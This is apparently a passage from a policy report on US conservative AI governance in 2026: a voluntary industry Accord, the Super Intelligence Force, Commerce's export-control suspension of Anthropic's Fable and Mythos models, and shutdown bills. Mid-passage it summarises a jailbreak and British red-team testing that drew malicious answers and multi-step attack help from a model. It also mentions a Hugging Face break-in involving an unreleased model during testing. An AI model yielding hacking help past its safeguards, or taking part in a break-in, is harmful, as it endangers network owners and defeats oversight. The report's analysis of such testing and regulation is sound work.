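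The board committee may also be weaker than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so an independent committee there could advise him but would have trouble overruling him.

The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called it morally binding and emphasized self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz. A company that falsely told customers it had commissioned an audit might be guilty of deceptive advertising, but the Accord is vague enough that most failures would be hard to prove. Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023. The Accord is more specific than those promises about who checks the work, and it acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

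The companies also promised to meet to establish safety standards. This could expose them to lawsuits, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Ball anticipated the problem in 2025, arguing that labs need a neutral intermediary to share safety information. A law could provide one or exempt narrow safety agreements, but a voluntary statement cannot protect its signers from private lawsuits.

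### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, once headed the SEC. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

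The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It is also reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how they could respond better under existing law. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science and technology council to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

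Officials described industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the Force's charter. The charter lets the administration extend the Force's work or transfer it to an agency, so the Force could still lead to a permanent regulator.

El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains that Clayton compared his approach to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC developed risk models with the industry. But financial regulators can punish a bank that refuses to cooperate. Public companies must file audited accounts, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. Clayton can only ask AI companies for the same openness, because his office gives him no power to require it.

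The Force did take on some responsibility for the Accord. Clayton said in October that it had agreed on a way to make sure the companies carried it out. On December 3 its members met the signers and set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place.
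- **By January 31, 2027,** each has minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

Deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has acted. By February, reporters will be able to ask each signer for the name of its auditor and the date of its committee meeting. But the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. If they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work, which California's new law forbids in a covered audit.

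The Force will also have little time to learn from the results. Its 120 days, counted from October 4, end on February 1, 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. It can report whether the companies hired auditors and held meetings, but probably not whether the audits made any model safer.

Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as containing many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation. To make the Accord's audits enforceable, a law would have to specify what standard the auditor applies, who besides the company receives the report, and what happens to a lab that fails.

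## Whether national-security measures are safety regulation under another name

The Accord leaves companies free to release any model they like. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control laws to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. Critics concluded that the administration had started licensing AI models despite its opposition to doing so.

The claim that national-security measures are safety regulation under another name depends on a definition. A measure is safety regulation if it makes building or releasing a model depend on how dangerous the model is, regardless of which law officials use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, by that standard, companies now "need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model".

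Others reply that national-security measures differ from safety regulation in purpose and target. A gun maker may sell a rifle in Texas that it cannot ship to Iran, and nobody calls the export ban a product-safety rule. The ban keeps a capability from an adversary, whereas a safety rule protects the public from the product. *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, an article from the IT auditors' association ISACA, states this premise when it describes export controls as "denying capability to others".

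Critics can reasonably demand more of a safety regulation than of an export control. Conservatives who wanted clear standards and proof of harm in the debate over SB 1047 should want them for any safety regulation, including one that officials call an export control. But if the June action was an ordinary export control, secrecy and wide discretion are normal.

### The June letter to Anthropic

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. It offered Mythos, with some of the safeguards removed, to a smaller group of organizations for cybersecurity work.

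On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent Nvidia the same kind of letter about the H20. The letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

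The concern was a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. *Fable's return and fallout* attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company warned senior officials that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. One official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not do so.

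Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder account. The company understood that the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, produced better evidence for the administration's case. The head of its red team reported on June 9 that testers had obtained malicious answers from Fable within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of an attack with software tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked this work to the letter, although later accounts point to Amazon. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide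 range of hacking abilities. AISI claimed only "substantial progress" toward one, so both statements could be true.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, and many people reach its models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that an American business could break the rule if a foreign employee used an internal tool connected to Fable. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

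Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly relented. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (Reddie 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable stayed offline. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, after Anthropic had added guardrails against the method the Amazon researchers found and committed to work with the government on standards for testing the security of AI models. Fable returned on July 1.

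Some of this fits the view that the letter was an export control. Mythos became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards, because Lutnick was satisfied with the people who would use it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, a gap that a safety agency would not have left.

But Anthropic could not verify nationality, so the government had in effect recalled Fable from the American market. The letter also covered Britons and Canadians, whose countries are American allies. Fable could return only once a danger in the model was fixed, so the letter meets the critics' definition of safety regulation even if its purpose was to keep hacking tools from foreign spies.

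### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

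Neither plainly covers a person typing a question into a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "deemed export" theory, which would be needed to make that connection. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Showing a Chinese engineer the source code of a controlled program can therefore require a license even if the code never leaves California.

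A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. BIS had earlier advised, most recently in 2014, that remote computing is not an export, which supports the same conclusion.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. It would be strange to treat the possibility of copying as a release for AI models but not for other software.

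Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority "plausible", though the facts were unclear. He suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop an item already under export control. That avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such items.

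The worldwide scope is the hardest part to defend. Mayer Brown thought the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. Commerce had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. Yet Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, while ordinary customers abroad still could not use Fable.

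Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Export-control decisions are exempt from the statute that companies usually rely on when they sue federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that a decision was unreasonable. Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week after the suit, which removed the immediate harm and may leave the main question unanswered.

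Commerce still holds the broader theory that remote access can require a license, since its November rule on rented chips also depends on it. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical limits for models in the temporary category that export rules provide for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to raise export-control concerns.

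### The administration's case and Anthropic's

The administration's best argument is that officials cannot wait a year for Congress to create a licensing agency if a public model can help a foreign intelligence service break into American networks. Officials asked Anthropic to pause, and it refused. The restriction lasted 18 days and ended after the company improved its safeguards, so the government may have acted on a real danger and stopped when it had passed.

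Anthropic accepted a government role in release decisions. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. In its response to Lutnick, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

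Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses. If one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, hardly any frontier model could stay on sale. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the problem, and the guardrails it later added suggest there was something to fix, although a company losing customers might have accepted almost any condition. But its argument about standards holds even if this jailbreak was serious. Lutnick did not say how secure a model has to be, so other developers could not tell from the case what they had to do.

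The recall also made cyber defense harder. About 200 organizations, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's cybersecurity program earlier in June, according to Fortune (2026). They lost that access for at least two weeks. A security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that the people who found the jailbreak had only asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

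CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, pointed out that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, and that Anthropic was already in a separate legal dispute with the administration. These facts do not prove retaliation. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, says the response may have reflected a legitimate concern or been disproportionate. Outsiders cannot tell which, because officials did not have to publish their evidence or defend it before a judge.

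### Comparing the letter with other measures

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an example of openly precautionary regulation. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Until the department was fully staffed and had written the rules, nobody could train or modify a covered system or deploy an unreleased one.

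After the pause, developers could resume work under the department's rules, much as they would under a licensing system, but superintelligence would remain banned. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ball wrote in February that AI was already helping to build its successors, so the ban might cover existing models if that ability alone were enough to meet the definition.

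The table applies the report's five questions to that bill and four other measures. The security column covers a hypothetical law requiring labs to meet RAND's top security level.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Chip controls | Security mandate | Voluntary testing | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it target?** | One company's two models; foreigners on paper, everyone in practice | Chip exporters and foreign buyers, especially Chinese ones | Labs with the most capable models | Labs with models above the NSA's secret threshold | Anyone using at least 10^25 operations in training |
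| **Is permission needed before release?** | Yes, to serve any foreigner | No, only to export chips or rent them out in large numbers | Not necessarily, but a lab below the standard must stop certain work | No, developers can decline | Release is banned during the pause, then subject to federal rules |
| **Who has to prove what?** | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce about its safeguards | The exporter has to show that the sale qualifies | The lab has to show that it meets the standard | Nobody; the NSA measures the model | The developer has to show that it meets the rules |
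| **How much discretion do officials have?** | Very wide, with no published standard | Wide, but within published limits on performance | Depends on how precisely Congress writes the standard | Wide over which models count, none over release | Congress orders the pause; officials write the rules and adjust the threshold |
| **Can a court review it?** | Only on narrow grounds, with the reasons undisclosed | Only on narrow grounds, but the rules are public | Normally yes | Barely, since the order creates no enforceable rights | Normally yes |
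| **Is it safety regulation by the critics' definition?** | Yes | No | Yes, if the model's dangers trigger the duty | Not on paper | Yes |

Chip controls best support the view that national-security measures are distinct from safety regulation. They depend on a chip's speed and who is buying it, and they let American labs train any kind of model. A security mandate is a mixed case. It protects model weights from theft, but if it applies only to dangerous models, developers must meet a safety condition before building one.

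The letter targeted far fewer companies than the Sanders-Casar bill would, but it otherwise gave Anthropic less protection than even SB 1047, whose first draft published its threshold and let developers certify their own models. A conservative who rejected SB 1047 for demanding an impossible proof of safety has at least as much reason to object when a cabinet secretary demands proof without saying how much is enough.

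### When a voluntary program binds

Companies can decline the cybersecurity review in Trump's June 2 order, but declining could hurt them in a later lawsuit. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with wide participation could become a standard of care. In a negligence suit, the jury asks what a careful company would have done. If most frontier labs submit their models for review, a lab that refused would have trouble showing after an accident that it had been careful.

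The threat of an export order is more direct. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step toward wider release. The government had just shut down a competitor's models after that competitor refused a request to wait.

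That is suggestive, but companies also have reasons of their own to release powerful models in stages. Anthropic restricted access to its first Mythos model in April, before the order existed. The Fable case also gives developers a reason to avoid voluntary testing, because Anthropic lost the model even though it had let two governments test it. A lab might conclude that cooperating gives officials more evidence to use against it without making an order less likely.

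The June 2 order's clause against mandatory licensing does not stop officials from using export law to restrict a model whose developer declines a review. To make the review voluntary in practice, the administration would have to promise to use its other powers only when it has specific evidence of danger, not merely because a company refused.

### Bills to block or shut down models

Several members of Congress want to give the government explicit power to stop an AI model. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated over such a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that they were aiming to let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would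 also have a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. A standard this vague would invite the complaint Ball made about SB 1047, that it demanded an impossible proof, although a court could at least decide case by case what was reasonable.

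Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump disagreed, saying the government already had adequate powers. Those powers include the export laws Lutnick used against Anthropic. If Trump refused to sign a blocking law, the government could therefore still intervene in release decisions, and the president's power would have fewer limits than the senators had in mind.

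By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In late November he was hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Moran presented the bill as stewardship rather than opposition to AI. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." In November he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, Lau and colleagues reported.

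The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also require them to report serious incidents within 15 days, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, more than half of OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025.

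Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the accident that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, but the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

The bill might also have missed Fable, because it applies to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and brought in at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, that exempts any new model until it has had a year of large sales. A threshold based on the whole company's revenue, like the one in SB 53, would close that gap.

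Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks a shutdown order from Homeland Security is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the federal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection applies mainly to the department's power to order a shutdown. The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism is easier to defend, because a company can use the mechanism without waiting for an official. The second objection would apply to nearly any minimum standard, including the building codes that most conservatives accept.

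The FRONTIER Act, which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan, would go further in one respect by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would also improve on the letter to Anthropic by giving the secretary a standard to meet, though much depends on who decides whether a risk is imminent.

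None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the Sanders-Casar bills were also in committee. Lieu wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the session ended on January 3. He will become chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which improves the bill's chances if he has to reintroduce it. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, published on December 4, found no consensus on which ideas would be in a final bill.

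Trump can also veto whatever passes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Sanders-Casar bill is very unlikely to attract that many, but a narrow bill with the support of Thune and Cruz might.

### Cato's case for narrow triggers and a judge

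The libertarian Cato Institute argued after the November elections that Congress should focus as much on limiting the president's power over AI as on regulating the industry. A president who can shut down a model at will can punish a company he dislikes or censor answers that offend him. Cato cited the administration's treatment of Anthropic as a reason not to trust the executive branch with such discretion, whichever party holds the White House.

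It would accept a power to stop dangerous models under strict conditions. Congress would name one responsible agency and set a clear threshold for action. The agency would have to prove its case to a judge before shutting a model down, and the developer would not have to prove that its model was safe. In an emergency the judge could hear the case quickly.

Cato's example of a clear threshold comes from a draft bill that Anthropic had offered to lawmakers. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Those numbers are easy to apply after a disaster, but to apply them beforehand an official has to predict what criminals would do with the model and how much of the damage would be attributable to the model. Ball thought nobody could make that kind of forecast honestly.

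Putting the burden of proof on the government shifts some of the risk created by this uncertainty from developers to everyone else. In the Fable case, showing that the model could find minor, known flaws would probably not have satisfied a judge. AISI's results did not show that $1 billion of damage was likely, but they might have persuaded a judge to order a short suspension while testers learned more. Either way, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence, and Anthropic could have responded to it.

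Requiring a judge's approval in advance would be too slow if AI agents were already attacking a hospital or a power company. The rules for foreign-intelligence wiretaps offer a possible compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately but has to apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could allow a similar emergency suspension of an AI model that would end automatically unless a judge extended it. Classified evidence could stay secret from the public. Under such a rule, the government would have had to justify the Fable restriction by June 19, a week before Lutnick first eased it.

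## Whether the two halves of the position fit together

Conservatives who expect AGI want a state that is strong enough to protect the technology but leaves the companies building it alone. Libertarians doubt that a government with so many new powers would leave those companies alone. Populists ask why a technology that needs this much protection should reach the public at all.

Disagreement within the group does not make its members inconsistent. Hammond wants to keep advanced chips from China and Sacks wants to sell them there, but each could still be consistent. Someone is inconsistent if he applies a principle to one case and ignores it in a similar one without giving a reason. Someone who held one view in 2023 and another in 2026 may have changed his mind, which is sensible if he learned something in between.

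### A guarded border and a free interior

The case for consistency starts from an old idea of government's role. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Gizmodo summarized, Ball said that America rests on "a foundation of ordered liberty", in which the state sets broad, lasting rules and applies them to everyone. For AI, the state would catch spies, control exports and pay for a few things that markets undersupply, such as tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. People inside the country would build and use AI without permission, under the same fraud and negligence laws as everyone else.

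Ball gives a deeper reason in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay he published after his first six weeks at OpenAI. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears a government that no longer needs human soldiers. He adds that income from data centers could replace taxes, leaving rulers with little reason to bargain with the public. He wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest.

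Fear of a government monopoly on AGI supports both halves of the position. Such a monopoly could let China dominate other countries or let the American government dominate its own citizens. Someone who fears both outcomes has good reason to protect American labs from China and also to keep them private.

Foreign and domestic matters are hard to separate when the state deals with frontier labs. A shipment of chips crosses the border at a particular time and place. A frontier lab is a private American company, but it owns what foreign spies most want, and foreigners can use its products from anywhere. Most security requirements the state could impose on such a lab would also change what Americans may do.

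### What officials can know

Ball opposes early AI laws mainly because he thinks lawmakers cannot foresee the harms. "We are usually wrong in our speculations, even the smartest of us," he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He would rely on markets to develop AI and on lawsuits to make companies careful, then pass narrow laws against harms that had appeared. As an example of bad foresight, he said the European Union's AI Act leaves out much of what now worries American voters.

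In his essay *2023*, Dean Ball explained why even a brilliant planner would struggle. He used the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of "computational irreducibility", which means that no calculation can reach the result of some processes faster than the processes themselves. If rain began to fall on a dry planet, nobody could predict exactly where its rivers would run 50 years later. A planner also cannot obtain some knowledge because it is spread among many people. No single TSMC employee, for instance, knows everything involved in making the company's chips.

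Ball used these points to argue that a superintelligent AI could not do whatever it liked. They apply at least as well to an official in Washington deciding which chips to restrict, where to put a data center or which research to keep secret.

The best reply is that the interventions these conservatives support require different knowledge from the regulation they oppose. Counterintelligence officers need to understand Chinese spies, whom they already study. Export officials need to know how fast a chip is and who is buying it, both of which they can find out. But a legislator who wants to regulate a model in advance has to predict what millions of people will do with it.

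This answer is good for espionage but weaker for chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had to rewrite its 2022 rule after Nvidia designed chips that the rule didn't cover. Supporters of export controls can fairly say that the mistake could be corrected, but so could a narrow rule for AI models if Congress wrote it to expire or let an agency revise it.

The reply fails for subsidies to particular technologies. A national defense rationale doesn't help the Energy Department predict which small reactor will be cheapest, and Hammond's proposal to build 200 reactors of one design would have required the department to guess.

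Forecasts of AGI are also speculation. If clever people usually guess wrong about the harms of AI, they may be just as wrong about a race with China that ends in superintelligence. Hammond can answer that he trusts his forecasts. Ball can say this less easily, because he wants much more confidence to impose a law than to make a bet. His skepticism best supports measures that would be useful even without AGI, such as protection against ordinary theft.

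### Guarding a model and selling it

Aschenbrenner wanted to guard AI labs like military bases. That conflicts with selling the labs' best models widely, just as guarding plutonium would conflict with letting shops sell it. Yet most conservatives who expect AGI want labs to keep selling millions of people access to some of their best models.

Deregulatory conservatives can reply that selling access is very different from losing the weights. A lab can cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it can't stop a thief from using stolen weights, so it is reasonable to fear theft more than sales.

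Wide access also helps defenders. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), a lecture that OpenAI published in November, describes "Black October", a set of disclosures of serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Frontier AI systems had found the flaws, and the people disclosing them hoped to get them fixed before criminals could use them. Ball expected other abilities with good and bad uses to follow, each setting off a similar rush to put the good uses into practice first. This approach suits software, which a company can sometimes repair within days, better than biology, where a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

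Ball's opposition to a ban depends on what he thinks intelligence can do. In 2023 he wrote that he would support banning AI development if he believed a system could master molecular nanoengineering, the construction of machines atom by atom, practically overnight. He did not believe this, because science requires experiments, which take time and money. He therefore expected that a hostile AI would fail to take over the world, even without safeguards. But he thought people might misuse AI with catastrophic results.

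Those beliefs are compatible with guarding a model and selling it, but much harder to reconcile with publishing the weights of a model the state is supposed to guard, because publication gives every foreign government what a spy would have stolen. Leicht adds that, unless someone intervenes, open models running on ordinary computers will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today. Open models lag behind the best closed ones for now, which gives conservatives time to decide what to do.

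Even for closed models, the argument depends on safeguards that work. If a jailbreak gives a criminal the same hacking ability he would get from stolen weights, then selling access is as dangerous as theft where that ability is concerned. To be consistent, someone who makes this argument would have to accept some condition on the release of any model dangerous enough to need military protection. Ball could accept one without abandoning his principles, since in *These Parchment Barriers* he agrees that a "small but serious category of risks" calls for collective action.

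### When the labs ask to slow down

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he thought the company might be building something that would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with him and put the odds of that above 10 percent. A few days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown and government regulation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in favor of it, according to The American Conservative.

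Republican leaders mostly refused to make the labs slow down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." He later called AI risk a hoax. Sacks told the labs to slow themselves down if they were so worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson also thought the labs could slow down without Congress. He rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet as soon as possible.

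Sacks has a point about motives, since a company that already leads the industry can benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the warnings as an attempt to get such rules. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that does not, and antitrust law discourages the labs from agreeing to slow down together. Aschenbrenner described the same competitive pressure on labs whose security measures slow research, and he thought it justified government action. A conservative who accepts his argument for security measures needs a reason to reject it for safety measures.

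Another reply is that China would keep going. Luke Nicastro criticized this reasoning in The American Conservative, writing that officials and their supporters have "settled on a master rationale, which is: beat China". He thought they were also preparing to blame all skepticism on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nicastro is right that "beat China" often takes the place of an argument, but a slowdown that bound only American labs would shorten their lead.

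A country with a larger lead can pause for longer without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead partly to leave time for a six-month pause. Sacks estimated that China was only three to six months behind, which would leave no room for one. Someone who believes the United States is in a race and accepts that estimate can consistently oppose a long pause, but should want a longer lead. Sacks instead supported selling advanced chips to China, which would probably shorten the lead and bring benefits only after many years. If AGI is near enough to rule out a pause, those benefits would come too late.

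Hammond avoids this conflict because he wants to deny China the chips. He and others who cite the race with China have yet to explain how large a lead would make them willing to slow down. If no lead would be large enough, they can no longer claim to want a lead for the sake of safety.

Some writers on the right think conservatives should be the ones asking for caution. Compact, a magazine that often criticizes free markets, called AI "the ultimate devil you don't know" and noted that a socialist, Bernie Sanders, was nearly alone among politicians in proposing a pause. Ball took the opposite view of conservatism in the interview with Mounk, admitting that he dislikes change but saying that stagnation is worse than creative destruction because it ends in gradual death. That is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it is weak against a six-month pause because development would resume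 afterward.

Ball's recent remarks also make it harder to treat the race as unavoidable. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience in October that people in the industry think machines will inevitably displace humans from control of governments and companies, and he urged the audience to reject that belief. If people can choose who runs their institutions, governments can presumably choose how fast to compete, though they would need China's cooperation.

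Laffin (2026) was gloomier in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*. He thought that regulation requires a shared morality the country has lost, and that the country's realistic course was to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Hoping that catastrophes will be small gives voters little reason to trust the people pursuing that policy.

### Thayer's alternative to the race

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants the AI labs to pursue different goals. In May, he argued in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Thayer, 2026) that a hands-off policy rests on the false assumption that "firms optimizing for profit will reliably safeguard" privacy, competition and civil liberties. In Townhall in November, he told the labs to "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement and start curing disease." Recursive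 self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors.

Thayer proposed a second White House accord, under which each lab would use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve customers and researchers. He cited an estimate that labs now use less than 40 percent to run their models for customers and researchers, which leaves at least 60 percent for everything else. His plan would cut that share to 25 percent. But a lab whose total computing power grew 2.4 times would again have as much for self-improvement as before, so a cap on the amount would hold better than a cap on the share.

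Thayer also thought evaluators "already embedded" under the first Accord could check compliance without a new agency. The companies had until December 31 to hire outside auditors, so the evaluators he was counting on might not have started work. His two articles don't quite contradict each other, since he wants outsiders to check the labs. But a voluntary pledge without penalties relies heavily on the companies, which he told conservatives in May not to trust.

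### Republican voters

The politicians who dismissed the warnings may disagree with their own voters. Thayer cites a September poll in which a majority of respondents, "Trump voters included", favored an immediate halt to superintelligence development. In another, 63 percent thought the technology could destroy humanity. He does not name the pollsters or give the question wording or sample sizes. It is also unclear whether most Trump voters wanted a halt or only some did. A question that mentioned China might have produced a very different answer.

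The American Conservative reported that most Americans think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits and support regulation. Some surveys find conservatives slightly more favorable to AI than liberals, while others find almost no gap. The March Gallup poll, in which most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, is better evidence of Republican opinion, but people can object to a data center's noise without having an opinion about AGI.

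Some Republicans now want restrictions on AI. Basu reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted a pause "at an absolute minimum". Another article in The American Conservative described a backlash against the administration's AI policy involving more than 60 Trump allies. These Republicans are still a minority among the party's leaders, but they make it harder to claim that only the left wants restrictions.

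### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 tested whether officials would use powers meant for foreign enemies against an American company. Ball told Mounk that Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department in June 2024 that let the military use Claude for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find, track and kill people without human involvement. Trump's Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept those restrictions.

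That fall, Undersecretary Emil Michael decided that the restrictions were too burdensome and tried to renegotiate. Anthropic gave way on some points but mostly held firm on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to a podcast from the Hoover Institution, the Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses or be labeled a "supply chain risk". Anthropic refused. By March, the Pentagon had ended the contract and applied the label, which it had never given to an American company.

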